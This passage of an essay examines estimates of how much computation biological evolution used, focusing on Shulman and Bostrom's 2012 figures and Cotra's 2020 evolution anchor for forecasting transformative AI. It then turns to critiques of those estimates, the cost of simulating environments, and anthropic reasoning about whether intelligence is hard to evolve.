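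He was more interested in the chance that the estimate was far too high. If there were even a 10 per cent chance that the project would become affordable within twenty years, he wrote, that might change his view of how soon AI could arrive, mostly because it would show how hard intelligence is to find by brute force. He gave more than a 1 per cent chance that a clear theoretical understanding of evolution would make the project manageable with the computers of 2014, given enough motivation. He did not calculate either figure, but they illustrate how an estimate this uncertain can matter even if its central value is impractically large, since a forecaster has to consider the whole range.

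Another commenter, Jeff Alexander, warned that people are bad at predicting the cost of large software projects. KatjaGrace replied that this would probably add only about a factor of two, which is tiny compared with the other uncertainties. A third commenter, leplen, objected that Bostrom had counted only the neurons and left out the fitness function, which he said takes the most computation in a genetic algorithm. He partly misunderstood Bostrom, who used the simulated brains to estimate the computation needed for the fitness function. But an animal's intelligence can be tested only if its brain has a body to control and surroundings to act in, and the estimate of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s doesn't include the computation needed to simulate either.

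## The evolution anchor in Cotra's 2020 forecast

Bostrom thought his estimate of evolution's computation was too uncertain to help much in predicting when human-level AI would arrive. Six years later, Cotra (2020) used a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which forecasts when a developer will be able to afford the computation to train transformative AI (TAI). Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra treated the evolution estimate as one of several possibilities for how much computation training would take, and gave each a probability.

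### From a computation requirement to a date

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. The requirement falls as researchers find more efficient methods, while the amount a developer can afford rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The forecast date is the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount. If a system needed 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods, training it would cost $10 trillion at 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a price Cotra considered optimistic for 2020. If better methods then cut the requirement by a factor of ten and computation became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to $10 billion, which a large company could pay.

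According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the efficiency of training would double every two to three years. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy.

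Because the requirement is uncertain, these assumptions produce a probability for each year instead of a single date. The chance of transformative AI came to about 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. Cotra gave her median as 2050, a date that no longer seems plausible, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

### The six anchors

Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would need, so Cotra made six estimates based on comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. She weighted each one by her probability that it was the right guide to the minimum requirement.

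| Anchor | What training is assumed to resemble | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^27 (10^28 after adjustment) | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Training a brain-sized network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
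| Medium-horizon neural network | Training a brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Training a brain-sized network with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The activity of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

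Epoch AI's summary gives slightly different medians and weights for the short and long horizons, but the same ones for evolution.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that a brain does about 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^24 FLOP over the first 32 years of life. She raised this by a factor of 1,000, partly because AI systems need far more examples than people do. She then assigned less probability to amounts of computation that developers could already afford, reasoning that if those amounts were enough, some company would probably have trained transformative AI already. This adjustment raised the median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

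The neural-network anchors assume a network that does about 10^16 FLOP for each second of its experience, ten times as much as a brain. It has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The three anchors differ in how long the network must act before a developer can tell whether a small change has improved it. If each parameter needs about one example and each example lasts a year (3 × 10^7 seconds), training takes about 10^38 FLOP, the same as the long-horizon anchor's median.

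Evolution also influenced the long-horizon anchor. Cotra thought transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that natural selection had improved this ability over hundreds of millions of generations. A generation typically lasted months or years, so she assumed by default that testing a change would take about as long. The genome anchor uses the same long periods, but assumes the network has only about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters.

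The evolution anchor also assumes that human-designed methods save very little computation. Engineers would start with something as primitive as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells and search about as efficiently as natural selection did. The anchor doesn't specify the size of the final system. Its median is a thousand times the long-horizon anchor's median, so Cotra's figures imply that modern training methods would need about a thousandth of evolution's computation, even if they had to develop the same ability and test each change for as long.

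### How Cotra reached 10^41

Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation that all living nervous systems do per second. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first ones to when animals split from other complex life, about 6 × 10^8 years ago. That is about 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16. Later in the passage she gave the time as about a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds, but a factor of three makes little difference here.

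For the second number she used nematodes, a group of tiny worms. An estimated 10^20 to 10^22 of them are alive at any time, and she took 10^21. The species biologists have studied most, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses. Cotra's figures for larger brains work out at roughly one FLOP/s per synapse, and she assumed that each worm does about 10^4 FLOP/s. Together the worms do 10^25 FLOP/s, and the total is:

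10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra chose nematodes by comparing them with people. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, seven billion people do 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, almost as much as all the nematodes. But the human population was far smaller for most of our evolutionary history, while the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same. She concluded that the average ancestor was tiny and did very little computation, so she treated it as a nematode.

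This comparison leaves out animals of intermediate size, including insects. Shulman and Bostrom counted 10^19 insects with up to 10^5 neurons each. A fruit fly's neurons have several hundred synapses each, so at one FLOP/s per synapse, insects with 10^5 neurons each would do about 4 × 10^26 FLOP/s in total, forty times as much as the nematodes. If insects typically have only a few thousand neurons, they would do about as much as the nematodes. Adding insects would therefore raise the evolution anchor by a factor of between two and forty.

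Cotra might have had a reason to leave insects out, because she described the anchor in two ways. She defined it as the computation in all animal brains, and Epoch AI's summary also describes it as covering many branches of the evolutionary tree. But when she multiplied the numbers, she described the result as the computation of our ancestors, which excludes insects. However, a count of our ancestors should also be much smaller than 10^21, because that is the population of a whole phylum of worms, and our ancestors at any one time belonged to a single species.

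Both counts treat nervous activity as a measure of what it took to produce human intelligence. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists this among the anchor's assumptions, along with the claim that FLOP are a reasonable way to describe that activity. A worm's nervous system does no floating-point arithmetic, so 10^4 FLOP/s is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate it.

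### The range around the estimate

Under the evolution anchor, Cotra's estimate of the FLOP needed for transformative AI was a probability distribution with a median of 10^41. She first allowed for uncertainty about each input, including how efficient AI systems might be compared with brains. She then widened the result, without moving its median, using a second distribution with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a skew towards smaller amounts.

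A symmetrical distribution of that width would put about a third of its probability outside the range from 10^36 to 10^46. Cotra stretched the lower side and shortened the upper one because she thought there was a substantial chance that engineers could succeed with much less computation than evolution used. She skewed the lifetime anchor in the opposite direction because she thought training might need much more computation than a human lifetime.

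She also saw a case for moving the median itself down. She thought there were relatively straightforward ways to improve on evolution, and she had already moved the lifetime anchor up by three orders of magnitude. Cotra gave several reasons for leaving the evolution anchor where it was:

- She wanted to keep the report simple, and this was the anchor she had spent the least time thinking about.
- She might have underestimated evolution's computation, for example by leaving out the precursors of neurons. In early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might also take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Leaving the median high was "an easy fudge" to make up for this.
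- Lowering it by more than three orders of magnitude would put it below the long-horizon anchor, which would be strange because the evolution anchor is supposed to represent less efficient methods.
- Some AI researchers would argue that training needs substantially more computation than evolution used. She disagreed, but thought the anchor should give their view some weight.

Only the second reason is about how much computation evolution used. The third is about keeping the anchors in a sensible order, so the evolution median depends partly on an uncertain estimate for neural networks. Cotra acknowledged that the work was rough and expected that more research could easily improve the inputs. The 10^41 figure is best read as a quick calculation that she chose not to adjust.

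### The weight and the date

Cotra's 10 per cent weight for the evolution anchor is the difference between two of her estimates. She thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and an 80 per cent chance that the long-horizon anchor's amount, or less, would be enough.

She supported the 90 per cent with evidence from AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft with about 10^23 FLOP. Together, the nervous systems in her estimate would do that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If AI training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons. AI systems had also made good progress at recognising objects and controlling movement, using vastly less computation than evolution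 needed, even though natural selection had strongly favoured these abilities in animals. This is good evidence that training is more efficient than evolution at particular tasks, but weaker evidence about general intelligence, because AlphaStar learned only one game, while animals had to cope with everything in their surroundings.

Cotra also argued that 10^41 FLOP was so far beyond anything developers could afford that even experts had little basis for being confident that training with it would fail. They seldom thought about training on that scale, so an expert could be very pessimistic about the AI of 2020 and still accept her claim. Her argument makes confident pessimism hard to justify, but it doesn't show that the training would work. She put the chance that 10^41 FLOP would be too little at 10 per cent. She thought 25 per cent would also be defensible, but she could not see how anyone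 would defend 50 per cent or more. She assumed that engineers would have the data and environments they needed, and she left out the cost of providing them.

To turn the anchor into a date, she assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two years, up to a total reduction of five orders of magnitude. The median would fall from 10^41 FLOP in 2020 to about 10^36 by 2100. At a steady pace it would reach the limit in about 33 years, so the figure for 2100 depends on the limit and hardly at all on the speed. She allowed a smaller reduction for every other anchor, such as two orders of magnitude for the lifetime anchor.

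In 2020, a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP, so 10^41 FLOP would have cost $10^24. If computation is a million times cheaper by 2100 and the requirement has fallen to 10^36 FLOP, the cost would be $10 trillion. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, writes in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, that the projected budgets reach $1 trillion and more. The median case would therefore still be too expensive at the end of the century, but only by a factor of ten or less. That gap is small for a distribution this wide, which helps explain why, as Karnofsky reports, the evolution anchor alone gives about a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2100. He called this analysis very conservative, because machine learning can make much faster progress than natural selection's trial and error.

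Cotra's forecast gives a 78 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives by 2100. The evolution anchor, which has a weight of 10 per cent, contributes only about five percentage points of this. It also contributes about five points of the 22 per cent chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive by then. Another ten of those 22 points come from the possibility that none of the anchors is high enough, in which case Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive before 2100. The other five anchors contribute the remaining seven.

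### Why the 2012 estimate was larger

With very simple models of neurons, Shulman and Bostrom's inputs imply about 3 × 10^44 FLOP, some 3,000 times Cotra's figure. Cotra counted worms rather than neurons, but *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so her estimate can be converted. Her 10^21 worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons, and 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. The table compares her estimate with the 2012 estimate using very simple neurons and with its corrected lower end, which simulates groups of neurons as single units.

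| | Shulman and Bostrom, very simple neurons | Shulman and Bostrom, corrected lower end | Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at any time | 10^25 | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 1,000 | 1 | 33 |
| Length of time (seconds) | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Total (FLOP) | 3 × 10^44 | 3 × 10^41 | 10^41 |

All three inputs contribute to the gap between the first and last columns. Shulman and Bostrom counted about 30 times as many neurons, assumed about 30 times as much computation per neuron and used three times as many seconds, which together make a difference of roughly 3,000 times.

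The neuron counts differ because the 2012 count consists mostly of insect neurons and the other mostly of nematode neurons. Adding the nematodes to the 2012 count would raise it by only about 3 per cent, so the 2012 count is the more complete of the two, though its generous assumptions about insects probably make it too high.

The estimates of computation per neuron differ because Shulman and Bostrom used the same figure for neurons in every animal, while Cotra's method depends on the number of synapses. A worm's neuron has about 25 synapses and needs little computation. A human neuron has thousands, and Cotra's estimate for the human brain works out to about 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, ten times the 2012 figure for a very simple model. Her method therefore gives a lower total only because she applied it to worms.

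Shulman and Bostrom assumed a billion years of evolution and Cotra about 600 million, which accounts for a factor of about 1.7 of the difference in time. The rest is there because Cotra rounded 1.9 × 10^16 seconds down to 10^16.

Cotra's total is close to the corrected lower end of the 2012 range, but largely by coincidence. She assumed about 30 times fewer neurons and about 30 times as much computation for each. These differences cancel, leaving only the factor of three from the different lengths of time, so the agreement is not good evidence that either number is right. If Cotra had used her figure of 33 FLOP/s per neuron with the 2012 neuron count, her total would have been about 3 × 10^42 FLOP. A count based on insect synapses could have given a similar result.

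Cotra's derivation of the anchor takes the date of the first animals from an online database of when groups of species diverged, and the number of nematodes from a blog post about wild-animal populations. It does not cite the 2012 paper. The two estimates thus rest on different calculations, but Paul Christiano was connected to both. He commented on Bostrom's version of the estimate in 2014, and Cotra wrote that her report emerged from discussions with him and Dario Amodei, who were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.

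Replacing 10^41 with 3 × 10^44 would make little difference to Cotra's forecast. The evolution anchor adds only about five percentage points to the chance of transformative AI by 2100, so raising its median could lower that chance by at most about five points. It would have even less effect on the median date, which depends mainly on the neural-network anchors. The change would matter far more to someone who uses the evolution figure as a ceiling on the computation required, because it would raise the ceiling 3,000-fold.

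## What engineers could skip, and the cost of simulating environments

The 2012 range and Cotra's 10^41 FLOP both include all the nervous activity of every animal they cover. Much of that activity did nothing to advance intelligence, so an engineer rerunning the search could skip it, which would lower the estimates. But evolution took place in an existing environment, and an engineer would have to simulate one. Both estimates leave out that computation, and including it would raise them. Nobody has a good estimate of the size of either change.

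### Waste that an engineer could avoid

Shulman and Bostrom listed several reasons why natural selection is an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Some selection produced things that engineers don't need to recreate, such as the molecules that cells use to store and release energy, since computers run on electricity. Other selection went into traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defences, which keep evolving because parasites keep evolving ways past them. Engineers could leave parasites out of a simulation.

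Even where intelligence helped, selection for it was often weak. Greater intelligence can require more energy and a longer childhood, and these drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. In very dangerous surroundings, most animals die before they can benefit from learning. Weak selection slows the spread of each useful innovation and delays later ones that depend on it.

Natural selection can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a very different design would be much better. An engineer who sees that progress has stopped can make the program try larger changes for a while, or arrange the tests in order of difficulty so that each small gain in intelligence earns a reward. An engineer can also learn from failures, whereas in nature the same lethal mutations keep recurring, and the failure of one does not make similar ones rarer.

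Cotra added two more inefficiencies. The size of a population depends on how many animals its surroundings can support, not on how many an efficient search would need, and she thought populations had probably been far too large. Reproductive success is also a noisy measure of ability, because it depends partly on luck. If a mutation raises an animal's expected number of surviving offspring from 2 to 2.002, and luck typically changes the number by one or more, it would take about a million animals with the mutation and a million without it just to make the difference as large as the random error. A test that measured the ability exactly would need only one of each.

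### Why the saving is hard to size

Shulman and Bostrom could say only that avoiding such inefficiencies might save "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" of computation. Nobody knows how much of natural selection favoured intelligence, or how smooth the path was from simple brains to complex ones.

Rough calculations suggest that some savings are much larger than others. If a thousandth of all selection favoured intelligence, a program that directed all of its selection toward intelligence might need about three orders of magnitude less computation. Avoiding lethal mutations would probably save less, because an embryo that dies before it has a nervous system does no neural computation and so adds nothing to the estimates.

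Simulating smaller populations could save far more computation. Cotra assumed 10^21 worms. If a million worms could evolve just as fast, the total would fall by fifteen orders of magnitude to 10^26 FLOP, less than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. But a million worms would probably evolve more slowly, by an amount that depends on how rare useful mutations are. If a mutation occurs once in 10^12 births, a population of a million needs about a million generations to produce it, while a population of 10^12 needs about one. Both need the same number of births, so the smaller population saves nothing. If useful mutations are common, a smaller population does save computation, because most of a huge one is redundant.

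The savings also overlap. Selection in small populations is bad at exploiting slight advantages because chance outweighs them. Less noisy tests reduce this problem, so an engineer can't estimate the savings from smaller populations and less noisy tests separately and then multiply them.

The starting point matters too. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gives ranges for three reruns of different lengths:

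| Rerun | Individuals | Generations | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent human history | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10^31 to 10^35 |
| All of *Homo sapiens* | 1 million | 100,000 | 10^35 to 10^39 |
| Mammals | 1 billion | 1 million | 10^39 to 10^43 |

The lower end of each range works out to 10^24 FLOP per individual, Cotra's figure for a human brain over 32 years. Because every individual has a human-sized brain, the mammal rerun can take more computation than Cotra's count for all animals. The two reruns that need less computation start with creatures that are already almost human, so an engineer would first need some other way to produce a brain at that level.

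### AlphaStar and fifty seconds of evolution

Cotra compared evolution with the training of AlphaStar, which took 10^23 FLOP, as one way to judge how wasteful evolution was. Here she assumed that our ancestors' nervous systems together did 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s, lower than the 10^25 FLOP/s behind her evolution anchor. At either rate, those nervous systems would in well under a second do as much computation as AlphaStar's training took.

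Training runs have since become much larger. The 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 corresponds to about 50 seconds of evolution at 10^25 FLOP/s, or nearly three minutes at the lower rate. By Cotra's reasoning, if training were no more efficient than natural selection, Grok 4 would be about as capable as a tiny jellyfish. It can write working computer programs, so training is clearly far more efficient at producing some abilities.

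The comparison is a weak measure of relative efficiency. It treats an estimated FLOP in a worm as equivalent to an actual FLOP in a chip. It also assumes that evolution's progress was proportional to the computation animals did, but *C. elegans* takes about three days to produce a new generation, so natural selection could have achieved nothing in 50 seconds, however many worms were alive. The 50-second figure depends mostly on the size of the population. With only a million worms, the same 5 × 10^26 FLOP would last about 1.6 billion years, longer than animals have existed.

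DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded games between people, and language models learn largely from text that people wrote. Part of these systems' advantage over evolution therefore comes from the products of evolved brains, which the first animals did not have, rather than from a better search method.

### Evolutionary search and gradient descent

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn argued that Cotra had given the evolution anchor too much weight, mainly because the standard method of training neural networks is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms and because developers can skip large parts of evolution by building human knowledge into their systems. He cut the anchor's weight from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, both in his best-guess version of her model and in a more aggressive one. He used 5 per cent for his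 personal view, which also allowed for considerations outside the model.

He kept the combined weight of the six anchors at 90 per cent, so the weight he took from the evolution anchor went to anchors that need less computation. His median date for having enough computation to train transformative AI was 2036, compared with about 2052 in his table for Cotra's model. Most of that difference probably comes from his other changes, such as smaller models and faster improvement in training methods, because the evolution anchor had little influence on her median.

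Hobbhahn had in mind stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters after each batch of examples. One backward pass through the network computes how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, and takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. An evolutionary method changes the parameters at random and measures only whether the score went up. Each test of a network with a billion parameters therefore yields a billion numbers with gradient descent, compared with one for the evolutionary method.

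In experiments, the gap is much smaller than a factor of a billion. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tested evolution strategies, a method that makes many randomly altered copies of a network and shifts the original towards the copies that score best. It matched a gradient-based method on most of the Atari games they tried, using three to ten times as much playing experience. OpenAI also reported that the method could be up to 1,000 times slower than gradient descent at learning to recognise handwritten digits.

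Games suit evolutionary methods better because the score often comes long after the move that earned it, so gradient-based methods can only estimate which changes would help. Animals face the same difficulty, since their reproductive success depends on a lifetime of behaviour. The Atari result may therefore be the better guide to evolution's efficiency, in which case gradient descent alone would save only a modest amount of computation. But the networks in these experiments were tiny compared with a brain, and nobody knows how the efficiency gap between the two kinds of method grows with network size.

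Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that animals learn during their lives much faster than they evolve. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each one made by natural selection. He also thought that each brain update probably accumulates information better than a genetic one. This suggests that engineers should rely mostly on learning and as little as possible on selection. However, natural selection produced the brain's ability to learn, and Cotra's long-horizon anchor allows for the possibility that training has to find that ability again.

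Engineers can also use AI to generate better variants. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, in which a language model generates modified versions of the best programs found so far and an automatic test scores them. DeepMind reported that thousands of candidates were enough, while FunSearch, its earlier system of the same kind, had used millions. Later that year, Sakana AI reported that its system ShinkaEvolve had found a record solution to the problem of packing circles into a square after only 150 candidates.

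These systems avoid one of the inefficiencies on Shulman and Bostrom's list, because a language model can recognise that a change resembles others that failed. The number of trials fell from millions to thousands, or by about three orders of magnitude, though the newer system also used more capable models. This reduction does not transfer directly to a rerun of evolution, because the language models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The problems also had quick, exact tests, and nobody has such a test for general intelligence.

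### The missing environment

Shulman and Bostrom thought a good test of an animal's competence might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime. Many AI programs of the time worked in simple worlds, such as collections of mathematical statements or tournaments of simple games, which need hardly any computation.

Shulman and Bostrom thought that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning and problem-solving would probably work better than an imitation of nature, which also rewards fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. A sceptic might reply that general intelligence can evolve only in a world much like the one our ancestors lived in. Simulating a physically realistic world would take far more computation than simulating a toy one, and simulating a world accurately down to the microscopic level would be infeasible. Shulman and Bostrom considered such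 extreme pessimism unlikely to be right.

Another option is to put simulated brains into robots, which would avoid the need to simulate physics. But robots operate in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years, and someone would have to build robots that could survive and reproduce in the wild.

Cotra left out the computation needed to simulate environments because she expected it to be substantially less than the computation needed to run the AI systems acting in them. That assumption is reasonable for a system that learns from text, because storing and reading text takes very little computation. It is harder to justify for a rerun of evolution, in which animals have to find food, escape predators and compete with one another.

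Nuño Sempere objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) that a program can't simulate neurons without simulating their surroundings, because a neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees and feels. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go, which needed a simulated board as well as a neural network. He accepted that a literal rerun of evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans, and he found the evolutionary argument persuasive for that reason.

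Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, but Sempere did not know how much a world that could produce intelligence would take. He mentioned the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and an Earth-sized planet with a complex atmosphere, which might need far more than any existing supercomputer has. He suggested that most readers should revise their forecasts by between 0.1 and 10 per cent. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the post, pointed out that an environment needing a tenth as much computation as the neurons would make no practical difference to the estimate, while one needing 10^10 times as much would make it far too low.

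### How much a simulated world might take

The table gives five possible worlds, each running for the 10^16 seconds that Cotra assumed. Her figure for the nervous systems was 10^41 FLOP.

| Simulated world | Speed (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft world | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 |
| The atmosphere, on an older supercomputer | 4 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^29 |
| A graphics card for every 10-metre square of the Earth's surface | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^40 |
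| A Minecraft world for every worm | 5 × 10^32 | 5 × 10^48 |
| Every atom in people and their surroundings | 10^44 | 10^60 |

Ahuja and Schmidt calculated the two smallest totals from Sempere's examples. Both are negligible compared with 10^41, but neither is a realistic guide, because a single Minecraft world has room for only a tiny fraction of 10^21 animals, and the atmospheric model divides the globe into cells about ten kilometres across, far too coarse to represent an animal's surroundings.

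The atmospheric total is also too high for the simulation described. The supercomputer took 1,518 seconds to simulate a day of weather, using about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, so 10^16 seconds of weather would take only about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A finer grid would need far more. Cells one metre across would be 10,000 times smaller in each horizontal direction and would need time steps about 10,000 times shorter, multiplying the computation by 10^12. The total would be about 5 × 10^39 FLOP, a twentieth of Cotra's figure for the neurons. With ten-centimetre cells, it would be about fifty times her figure, even without simulating soil, plants or oceans.

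One reply to Sempere began with how much computation an engineer could add without noticeably changing the estimate. If the neurons need 10^25 FLOP/s, another 4 × 10^24 makes little difference. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^14 square metres, that is about 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, or nearly a high-end graphics card for every ten-metre square. This would probably be enough for detailed physics on the scale of a large animal, and using a smaller planet or simulating empty areas in less detail would save more. But each of Cotra's 10^21 worms would get only about 4,000 FLOP/s for its surroundings, which is too little for detailed physics, so the reply works only if tiny animals don't need a detailed world.

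*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argued instead that counting neurons ignores most of what evolution did. Mutations change DNA, so a rerun of evolution might have to simulate molecules. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the post assumed 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplied by a million for other organisms and the environment, and allowed one FLOP per atom per second. They thought one FLOP was probably far too little and the factor of a million arbitrary, but they also doubted that every atom in the human body mattered for intelligence. An estimate of 10^60 FLOP shows how much computation molecular detail would add, but it isn't evidence that evolution needed such detail.

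Even with enough computation, the simulation could take too long. To simulate 600 million years in one year, a program would have to run 600 million times faster than real time. If it updated its neurons every simulated millisecond, each update would have to finish in less than two trillionths of a second. A processor running at five billion cycles a second takes about 120 times as long to complete a single cycle, so even at one cycle per update, the simulation would take about 120 years. Simulating fewer animals would reduce the computation but not the time. The engineer would have to shorten the animals' lives, reduce the number of generations or start from a more advanced brain.

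Ahuja and Schmidt originally planned to calculate how much computation simulating the environment would take. They spent about five hours on how the computation grows as a simulation includes more interactions, and about fifteen on how simple a world could be and still produce intelligence, but got no reliable answer to either question. They also noted that nature did not produce its environment by doing arithmetic, so there is no amount of FLOP to measure. A researcher could instead estimate the computation needed for a smaller world with fewer animals, but the result would depend on a guess about what could produce intelligence and would no longer be an estimate of what evolution actually took.

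## What our own existence shows about how hard intelligence was to evolve

Shulman and Bostrom's 2012 range and Cotra's 10^41 FLOP are both estimates of the activity of nervous systems on one planet, Earth, where the search for intelligence succeeded. They are a guide to what engineers would need only if intelligence was not hard to evolve, so that a second search would probably succeed too. The fact that evolution produced us is much weaker evidence for this than it looks.

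### Why being here proves so little

Shulman and Bostrom traced the weakness to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places with observers can supply evidence. Planets where intelligence never evolved have nobody on them to notice, so every civilisation will find that its own planet produced intelligence, whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000.

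The bias also affects what we can infer from the lucky accidents in our past. *Observer selection effects* lists several, including a moon that steadies the Earth, a giant planet that deflects comets and an unlikely chemical event that produced the first cells. Any intelligent species that needed such accidents to exist would find them in its history. We therefore can't infer from a long list of them that we are unusual among civilisations, or from our existence that intelligence is common.

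Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, you update the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying them by the ratio of the probabilities that each gives to the evidence. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) applies this rule to the origin of life, following an argument by the physicist Brandon Carter. We were bound to find life on Earth whether life starts easily or hardly ever, so both hypotheses give the evidence a probability of 1. The ratio is therefore 1, and the odds don't change. The same calculation applies to intelligence, so someone who began with odds of three to one against Non-hard Intelligence should keep those odds. Our existence rules out only the possibility that intelligence cannot evolve at all.

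*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) rejects this reasoning. Before life began, Earth was no different from any other lifeless planet of its kind, so the paper treats it as a representative example and its later history as evidence from a single case. But nobody picked Earth out in advance. A winning lottery ticket also looks like every other ticket before the draw. If you had chosen that ticket beforehand and it won, you would suspect that most tickets win, but if you hear only from winners, you learn nothing about the odds.

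A planet picked in advance would very probably produce intelligence under Non-hard Intelligence, but would have a 1 in 10^1000 chance of doing so under Hard Intelligence. If we treat Earth as such a planet, the evolution of intelligence here multiplies the odds in favour of Non-hard Intelligence by about 10^1000. One of the two leading rules for reasoning about our own existence gives the same answer.

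### Two rules and a coin toss

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of observers called your reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The assumption doesn't require that any such draw took place. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) offers a modest reading of the idea, in which you don't know what your memories will be before you look at them, but they must be one of the sets of memories that the universe contains.

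The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

Shulman and Bostrom compared the rules using a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or talk to anyone else. You know all this, and then you discover that your room is among the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

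Under SSA, if the reference class is everyone God created, heads and tails are equally likely before you learn your room number, because everyone in the class is in your position either way. All ten people are in the first ten rooms on heads, but only ten in a thousand, or 1 per cent, are on tails. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms is therefore a hundred times as likely on heads, and it raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

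Under SIA, tails starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, because a thousand people would be in your position instead of ten. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by a factor of a hundred, as it did under SSA, so the odds end up even. This fits SIA's way of counting, since ten people are in those rooms whichever way the coin lands.

| Rule | Chance of heads before you learn your room | Chance of heads after |
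|---|---|---|
| SSA, with everyone in the reference class | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The rules agree about how much the room number matters. They disagree about whether the bare fact of existing is evidence.

Shulman used the example of a radio show to explain why our existence might be evidence that many people exist. The host flips a coin and calls one random number from the telephone directory on heads, or a hundred on tails. If your phone rings, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. SIA treats existing like getting the call. A supporter of SSA can answer that the people the host doesn't call still exist, unlike people God never creates.

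For a given hypothesis, let *n* be the number of observers who would be in exactly your situation if it were true, and let *r* be the number who would be in your reference class. SSA multiplies the hypothesis's prior probability by *n*/*r*, and SIA multiplies it by *n*. In God's Coin Toss, after you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, *n* is 10 on both hypotheses, while *r* is 10 on heads and 1,000 on tails. The choice of reference class affects SSA's answer but not SIA's. If the class includes only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, *r* equals *n* on both hypotheses, and SSA's probability of heads stays at 1/2.

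### What SSA lets us learn about evolution

Shulman and Bostrom applied SSA with a reference class such as "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings". Whether Hard or Non-hard Intelligence is true, every member of that class belongs to a civilisation that evolved, so finding that we evolved doesn't change the odds of either hypothesis. This formalises the intuition that we can't tell from our existence alone which hypothesis is true.

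The result depends on leaving animals out of the reference class. In *SIA > SSA, part 1*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses another coin toss to illustrate the difficulty. God creates one human and nine chimpanzees if the coin lands heads, and ten humans if it lands tails. You find that you are human. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, the probability of finding this was 10 per cent on heads and 100 per cent on tails, so the probability of heads falls to 1/11. If they don't belong, it stays at 1/2. Under SIA it is 1/11 either way, because only the number of humans matters.

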